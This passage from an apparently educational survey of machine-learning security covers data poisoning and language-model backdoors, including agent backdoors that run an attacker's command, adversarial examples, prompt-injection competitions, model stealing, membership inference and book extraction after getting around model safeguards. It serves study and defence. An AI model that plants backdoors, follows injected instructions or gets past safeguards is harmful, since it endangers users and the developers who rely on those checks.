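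The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

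The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. To test it, they gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The same openings without the trigger still produced normal text. Results were more similar across model sizes with 500 documents than with 250. Anthropic's charts for 250 documents show perplexity rising by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the two largest. The smallest model had the highest share of poison in its data, so this difference runs against the old assumption.

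Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
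| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. A similar-looking phrase did not cause the switch. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

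One possible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it hardly affects what the model learns to do after the trigger. The model only has to train on the poisoned examples often enough to learn the pattern.

This means an analyst should describe an attacker's capability in a threat model as a number of documents rather than a share of the training data. Very few attackers could control 0.1% of a dataset with hundreds of billions of tokens, but anyone with some websites and patience might be able to get a few hundred documents into it. A larger dataset no longer protects the model by diluting the poison, and it probably draws on more sources that an attacker could reach.

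Spot checks would rarely find so little poison. If an inspector divided the 13-billion-parameter model's training data into passages as long as a poisoned document and read 10,000 of them at random, the chance of finding even one poisoned passage would be about 1 in 60. Random checks make more sense for the insurer, whose training set is small enough that a year of false claims would be a noticeable share of it.

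Anthropic doubts that the result helps attackers much. In its view, the main difficulty for attackers was always getting their text into the dataset, and anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Changing particular answers

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on planting false medical claims in training data, using the Pile, a public collection of text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appeared more than 14 million times in the Pile. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered text repeated the false claims more often and also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

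The researchers then reduced the poison to 0.001% of the training data. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, but that figure means little without a clean model's error rate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives a more useful comparison, a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would not have detected the problem.

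Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the attacker would still need to poison 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million of the model's 2 trillion training tokens. The backdoor results suggest that fewer may be enough. But a false claim about a drug may require more poisoned data than a backdoor does, because the training data also contains true statements about the drug and almost nothing that conflicts with a backdoor trigger.

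In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Poison made up 0.01% of the data in one run with a 65-million-parameter model and 0.001% in another with a 709-million-parameter model. Because the larger model trained on more text, both were trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Their preference for the favoured company rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. This comparison suggests that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data, although other pairs of runs match less closely.

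### Getting poison into the data

These researchers added the poison to their own datasets, but an outside attacker has to get it past whoever collects the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this. One uses datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each developer downloads separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later developers receive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such image dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60.

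The other method relies on the predictable order in which Wikipedia copies its articles. An attacker can estimate when Wikipedia will copy a page and edit the page just beforehand. The copy may contain the false text even if a volunteer removes it from the live page soon afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical training collection.

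Graf and colleagues asked how much poison would be left after developers had cleaned the data. They simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages, using a real sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the comments inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

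$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

To get 250 documents through, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,000 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they tested the filters of only one open dataset and posted nothing on live websites, many of which may block automated comments. Online advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but this route failed because the main content of an advertisement did not reach the plain text that developers train on.

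The two studies are not directly comparable because the inserted comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments could plant a backdoor.

### Surviving later training

The effect of poisoned pre-training data also has to survive later training on example conversations and people's preferences. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survived these stages, but they found that more training on ordinary text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

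Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the brand preference that poisoning had caused. After pre-training with 0.1% poisoned data, Graf and colleagues' largest model preferred the favoured company 19 points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning cut the gap to less than 3 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, so larger models recovered better in this experiment. In the medical study, Alber and colleagues tried instruction tuning, a similar kind of fine-tuning, but TechSpot reports that it did not repair their models.

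The gibberish experiment also left open whether a few hundred documents could teach a model to do something harmful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not prove anyone could use 250 documents to make a frontier model steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the closest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pre-training text, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The later training was clean and included reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command.

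The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the training data poisoned and a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, the rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, in the same order. Models trained on clean data never ran the command, and the poisoned models almost never ran it without the trigger.

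For these rates, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. A rate of 92.7% on this measure is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. The measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than a single user would find it. It may also partly explain why backdoors seemed to last better than brand preferences.

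Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison in the largest model, using the rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching model with 0.1% poison. They ran this test only once, and the attack succeeded slightly less often in a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents, so the exact figure is probably due to chance. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. Training a model to take a harmful action may therefore require more poison than training it to produce gibberish, although the two studies also differed in their later training and in how they measured success.

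The models these researchers trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success rose with model size in every version of their experiment, but they tested only three sizes. Many developers now also add a middle stage of training on high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it.

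### Testing the defences

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, which Gilmer and colleagues also noted as an advantage for the defender. To use that advantage, the developer has to find the poison, and most detection methods are older than today's language models.

Many defences against poisoned training data were designed for classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that looks for training examples whose internal representations stand out, another that tries to reconstruct possible triggers from the finished model, and a third that removes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the rest. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that filters that look for words strongly linked to one label need labels, which ordinary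 text lacks, and that methods that alter a model's weights can damage useful weights.

A newer approach is to have a language model rewrite the training data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting examples before fine-tuning defended against both backdoors and poison without a trigger. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting pre-training data removed the signal from unnatural text such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. This is to be expected, because a good rewriter preserves meaning, and a false claim does its harm through its meaning.

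Developers could also treat web comments differently from the rest of a page, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Both measures depend on knowing where each piece of text came from, which some security frameworks recommend recording. Neither measure would do much against the insurer's fraud ring, because its false claims come from real policyholders through the proper form.

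A company that downloads somebody else's model usually cannot inspect its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for this situation, provides deliberately poisoned models and tests whether a defender can recover their triggers from the weights alone. Some of these models showed signs of poisoning, such as unusual scores on truthfulness tests or a general increase in how easily they could be prompted into harmful answers. But the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability. Normal test scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

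The remaining defences are designed for cases where some poisoned data gets through. Alber and colleagues built a program that checks a model's medical statements against a database of established facts. It caught 91.9% of harmful statements, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where they did the work, and roughly four in five of its warnings were correct. This works because many medical claims can be looked up, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot about.

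Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do, for example by isolating them from the rest of the computer and requiring a person to approve risky commands. David C proposed much the same limits against prompt injection. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use them, since a backdoored agent still has to issue a command before it can do any damage.

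## Experiments on trained models and their outputs

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still send inputs to the finished model and study its outputs. The attacker may want to cause a wrong output, copy the model, or learn about its training data. Researchers have done all three in experiments, but the results depend heavily on how much they let the attacker see, which ranges from only the model's answer to every weight in the network.

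### Small changes to an input

Training reduces a model's loss, the measure of its error, by adjusting the weights. Evasion leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\eta),\,y\big)$$

This is the worst-case loss for one input *x* with correct answer *y*, which researchers use to measure robustness. The attacker adds the change *η*, and *ε* is again the most that any single pixel may change.

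A person can solve this by hand for a linear classifier, such as one that sorts four-pixel pictures into 7s and 3s. The classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "7".

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original picture | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 ("7") |
| Altered picture | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 ("3") |

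With a budget of *ε* = 0.1, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change reduces the total by 0.1 times the size of the pixel's weight, so the total falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. Random changes of the same size would usually partly cancel out.

Larger pictures make the attack easier because the small changes add up over more pixels. If a picture had 784 pixels and the weights were the same size on average, changing each pixel by only about 0.0005 would let the attacker lower the total by 0.8.

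In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s to fool a linear classifier that distinguished between them. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones. They changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel in the originals is either ink or blank paper.

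Deep networks have no such exact solution, so Goodfellow and colleagues used an approximation. They calculated the gradient of the loss and used it to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value by *ε* to increase the loss. One network misread 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of clean and altered images, a defence known as adversarial training, which reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

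One explanation for why deep networks are vulnerable to the attack is that they behave almost like a linear classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this. It found that a network's output bends more sharply in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The attack still works on deep networks, but the linear explanation may not be the reason.

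The attacker in these experiments needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient. An attacker without them could build a similar model, attack that one and hope that the altered images also work on the target. When Goodfellow and colleagues made images using the adversarially trained network, the original network misclassified 40.9% of them. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images made using the original. Both networks were trained on the same collection of digits, which a real attacker might not have. The insurer's fraudster, who has neither the weights nor the old claims, would have to rely on trial and error.

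### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who poisons data has to commit first, and the developer can respond. In evasion, the developer commits first by releasing a model with its defences in place, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like.

If the defence is a step *d* that cleans up each input before the model receives it, the attacker's problem becomes:

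$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(d(x+\eta)),\,y\big)$$

Testing the defence with altered inputs made for the undefended model can make it look stronger than it is. Suppose the owner of the four-pixel classifier starts rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.06. An attacker who doesn't know about the rounding would stop at 0.04, which is enough to bring the undefended total down to −0.02. Rounding then undoes every change, the total returns to 0.3, and the owner reports that the attack never works. An attacker who knows about the rounding uses the whole 0.06, so each pixel rounds the wrong way and the total drops to −0.5. The defence has made the attack stronger, since without it the same change would have brought the total down only to −0.18.

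The same caution applies to the 17.9% error rate after adversarial training. This figure is a minimum because it comes from the quick one-step attack used in training. A more thorough search within the same budget might cause more errors.

Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, that got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its own rules. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that some defences beaten in this way had reported attack success rates of 0%.

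A buyer who reads that a product blocks 99% of attacks should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the product worked and could change their attacks in response. If they used a fixed list of old attacks, the figure mostly measures how well the product blocks those particular attacks.

### Prompt injection

The small-change rule makes little sense for prompt injection. Someone who writes a product review or an email can put anything in it, so the limits on an attacker are where the text appears and how long it is. The attacker's goal also differs, because an agent's wrong output can be an action, such as sending a file to a stranger.

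Researchers have mostly measured how often attacks succeed by inviting the public to attack models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions when participants placed them in outside material that the model read, compared with 5.7% when they typed them into the conversation. The overall success rate per attempt was about 3.4%. On a selected set of the attacks, success rates for most models approached 100% within ten queries.

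Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition with a harder task. Participants controlled part of one source, such as an email, file or web page, and had to make an agent take a harmful action without revealing any sign of it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

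Success rates varied a lot between tasks. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their attempts evenly, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. A company using that model would want to know whether its application resembled the scenarios in which attempts succeeded.

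Unlike an ordinary attacker, participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, could see which tools the agent had already used, and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. However, the figures seem to understate vulnerability in one respect, because the count of attempts includes rough drafts that participants never submitted for judging. A patient attacker who discards failed drafts has a higher chance of eventually succeeding than the success rate per attempt.

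The two competitions do not show that models became much safer between 2025 and 2026, because the later one used different models and scenarios, counted attempts differently and required concealment. Dziemian and colleagues made a better comparison by replaying 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison still favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the older model and none for having worked on the newer one.

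### How output scores gave away a model's width

An intruder could copy all of a model's weights, but an ordinary customer may also be able to work out some of them from the model's answers. In 2024, researchers recovered a small part of several commercial language models this way.

Before producing its next token, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The length *h*, known as the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

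The scores therefore look like 32,000 separate pieces of information but contain at most 4,096. A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows why. Each column on the right holds the four scores that the model gives for one prompt:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{hidden states}}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{scores}}
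$$

The attacker sees only the scores. The first two columns are independent, but the third is the second minus the first. Every new column will also be a combination of the first two, because only two hidden numbers in the model vary. The number of independent columns is the rank of the score matrix, which here equals the model's width of two. In general, the rank can't exceed the width, and it reaches the width once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts.

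Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the idea on open models whose widths they could check. With Pythia 1.4B, each new prompt added an independent column until there were 2,048. Because computers round numbers, in practice the researchers looked for a sudden drop in how much each further direction contributed to the scores. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 rather than 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

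The attack also recovered the matrix *W* from the same scores, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. In the toy model, the attacker would learn that the third score is always the first plus the second, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. These relationships fully describe the last layer except for how the model represents its hidden numbers.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that displayed the full list of scores, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the other scores from this information. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. Finding the width of the small models *ada* (1,024) and *babbage* (2,048) cost $1 and $2, and recovering their whole last layers cost $4 and $12. They also found the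 widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were correct and asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. The researchers did not extract the last layers of these two models, which they estimated would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

The attack depended on two features of the service rather than on any weakness in how OpenAI had trained the models. After the researchers disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the researchers had suggested was to stop customers from using both features in the same query.

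Carlini and colleagues obtained only a small part of each model. In LLaMA 7B, the same layer would be a matrix of about 131 million entries, or 2% of the weights. They saw no obvious way to reach the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had. They presented the result as proof that customers could extract precise information from a commercial model, which nobody had shown before.

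### Training a new model on another model's answers

An attacker can also copy what a model does without learning any of its weights. The attacker sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation, and they often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing. A high-fidelity copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input, while a high-accuracy copy only has to do as well as the original on a particular kind of task. Recovering weights serves the first aim, and distillation usually serves the second. For example, a rival of the insurer could file thousands of test claims and train its own classifier on the decisions. The rival would have a useful fraud detector, but it would not know how wide the insurer's network was,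 and the two classifiers might give different results on unusual claims.

Distillation also differs in needing only ordinary answers, so the changes OpenAI and Google made in 2024 did nothing to prevent it. A company can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns in them, but a distiller's questions may look much like a busy customer's. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights through queries adds much to the danger that distillation already poses. For most companies it probably doesn't, since a competitor who wants the product's abilities has little use for one matrix of weights.

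### Membership inference as a comparison of two likelihoods

The third goal is to learn about the training data. For example, the curious broker used membership inference to find out whether one person's record was in it.

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a very low loss might indicate that the record was one of them. But some records are easy whether or not the model has trained on them. The insurer's classifier would be confident about an ordinary kitchen fire even if it had not been trained on that claim.

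Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by comparing two likelihoods for each record:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \text{model trained with the record})}{p(s\mid \text{model trained without the record})}$$

*s* is the target model's confidence in the record's correct label, on a scale that makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. To estimate the two likelihoods, the attacker trains a few hundred models of the same kind, half with the record and half without. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the label and checks under which curve *s* is more likely. If the two likelihoods were exact, no other test based on *s* could find more members at the same rate of false alarms.

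Suppose the target gives a confidence of 4 to each of two claims, and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Claim | Average confidence without it in training | Average confidence with it in training | Likelihood ratio at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kitchen fire | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Piano lost in a canal | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |

The simple test would treat these claims alike. The comparison shows that a confidence of 4 is no evidence either way about whether the insurer trained on the kitchen fire claim, but is fairly good evidence that it trained on the piano claim.

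The attacker needs the full record and its label, the target's confidence scores, similar data to train on, and enough computing power to train the extra models. For the small image classifiers in the study, training took only about six minutes per model.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these tests by accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this measure with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it exposes some users with certainty.

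They recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members) and then measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attacker finds). They compared their test with the simple one on two standard datasets of small photographs.

| Photographs | Test | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
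| CIFAR-10 | Loss only | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss only | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The difference in accuracy is only about four percentage points in each case, but the simple test never identified members reliably. Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images that it rated most likely to be members, only 48% actually were members. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members by their high losses, which does little harm to privacy.

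False alarms matter even more when members are rare. Suppose the broker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the insurer's training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the broker would wrongly flag 99 people, so about half of those flagged would be mistakes even if the test caught every member. At a rate of 0.1%, the broker would wrongly flag about 10.

### Membership in language models

Several early attacks that tried to identify a large language model's training texts seemed to work well because of a flaw in the tests. Researchers took training texts from before the date when the developers stopped collecting data and other texts from after it, so the two groups also differed in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which programs with no access to the model beat the best reported attacks on such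 tests by telling the two kinds of text apart. In fairer tests, such as those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the attacks often did little better than guessing.

The attacks might have been too weak, since few researchers could afford to train hundreds of language models for comparison, or language models might retain little trace of a single document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 comparison models for each target.

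The test did only slightly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. It stayed below 0.7 for every model in the study trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, and was only 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. Training on the same data ten times raised the AUC to 0.797 for one smaller model, but developers of large models don't normally repeat their data so often.

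*CheckMIABench* (2026) reports an even weaker result. It compares text a model had already trained on with text due later in the same randomly ordered pass through the data, so the two groups should not differ in style. None of the attacks tested on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

Banaei and colleagues came closest to a proper randomised trial. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and its order. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. To select these, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The institute's own model was an almost perfect comparison because it had trained on the same data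 without the insertions.

For documents inserted once, the attacker's success depended mostly on the comparison model:

| What the attacker has besides the target model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 0.566 | Not reported |
| An earlier published version of the model | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained from the published recipe | 0.745 | 14 |
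| The same model without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

No real attacker would have the comparison model in the last row. Even with that model, the test found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate, and a refined version found 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99% of those the original test flagged would be false alarms.

The same faint signal becomes strong when an investigator combines many documents. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher with thousands of articles is in a much better position than a person with one letter, provided that the publisher also has similar articles that the developer definitely did not use. This comparison is essential because training on some documents also raises the probability that a model assigns to similar ones.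 The probability of research papers that the researchers had never inserted rose too, and that rise was nearly twice as large as the additional rise from inserting a paper.

Repetition also made individual documents easier to detect. The share of research papers found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one insertion to 79% after eight, though the second figure is approximate because it rests on only about 100 pairs. Short question-and-answer posts were easier to detect than research papers, with 52% found after one insertion when the researchers set a separate threshold for that kind of text.

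A threat model for a large language model could reasonably give low priority to someone checking whether one ordinary document was in the training data. The insurer should be more cautious about its classifier, because it is small and may go through the same few years of claims many times during training. That makes it more like the image classifiers than like OLMo.

### Recovering the training text itself

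Training-data extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training text. This is possible because models memorise some passages and can complete them from the opening words. In a common test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests for memorised text from 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models retained little of some books, while the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several others, and a few in full.

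Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against this, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
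|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, while the other two models complied with a direct request. These are the highest figures from single runs with different settings, so they aren't a ranking of the models. The researchers picked mainly books that Llama 3.1 was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at that point.

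Of the attacks on training data, this one needed the least access to the model, since Ahmed and colleagues had only a customer's access and saw no scores or probabilities. But it needed more prior knowledge of the text. They already had the opening of each book and the full text to check the results against. Someone looking for an unknown patient's letter would have neither, and couldn't easily tell a memorised letter from an invented one.

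Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily an attacker can detect a training record through membership inference and how easily the attacker can extract it. Of the 1,000 passages that their test most confidently identified as training data, 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability, and the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Famous novels are probably different because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet, so a model may train on the same sentences many times. Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore help against both attacks.

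### Success rates and the frequency of attacks

None of these percentages measures how many people attempt an attack. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their competition results as the frequency of real-world attacks, because a $40,000 prize fund attracted the attackers and the organisers supplied information that a criminal would have had to find out. They add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

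The insurer's assistant reads 2,000 letters a day, or 730,000 a year. The table shows how many prompt injections would succeed each year under two guesses about how many letters contain one, using the lowest and highest success rates from the competition.

| Letters containing an injection | Successes a year at 0.5% | Successes a year at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 620 |

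Choosing the most resistant model instead of the least resistant one reduces successes by a factor of 17. The two guesses about the letters differ by a factor of 100, and laboratory experiments cannot determine which is more accurate.

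## Incident reports from deployed systems

Incident records cover attacks outside the laboratory. Most come from case collections, the press, notices about software flaws and companies' own statements.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It illustrates these methods with case studies, some of which outsiders submit. When the project began in 2020 under another name, its organisers sought case studies of attacks on commercial systems already in use, and told contributors to check that they had permission to share the details. A company that has quietly fixed an embarrassing problem has little reason to contribute.

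The AI Incident Database draws on news coverage, so it usually includes an incident only if someone was harmed and a journalist reported it. Vulnerability notices start when someone finds a flaw in a program and tells its maker. The flaw then gets a public reference number, known as a CVE number. A notice establishes that the flaw exists, but not that anyone has used it. The system also suits faults in a particular version of a program, so one insurer's tendency to trust claims about washing machines is unlikely to get a number.

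Company statements can contain far more detail, but the company decides when to publish them and what to leave out.

### Why the record undercounts

An attack has to pass several filters before it enters the record. If *N* is the number of attacks, the number recorded is roughly

$$R = N \times d \times t \times p$$

where *d* is the share that victims detect, *t* is the share of those that they trace to a cause, and *p* is the share of traced attacks that somebody publishes. If victims detected half of all attacks, traced half of those and published one in ten, the record would contain one attack in 40.

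Nobody knows what fraction of attacks is recorded, and it must differ between kinds of attack. Using a stolen password leaves a trace, such as a login at an odd hour. If a curious broker probes an insurer's model, the queries look like ordinary work, so the insurer might never detect them. The record therefore probably underrepresents attacks peculiar to machine learning relative to conventional break-ins. A rise in recorded cases is also ambiguous, since better detection or more energetic collection of reports would produce one even if attackers did nothing new.

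### A count of 89 attacks

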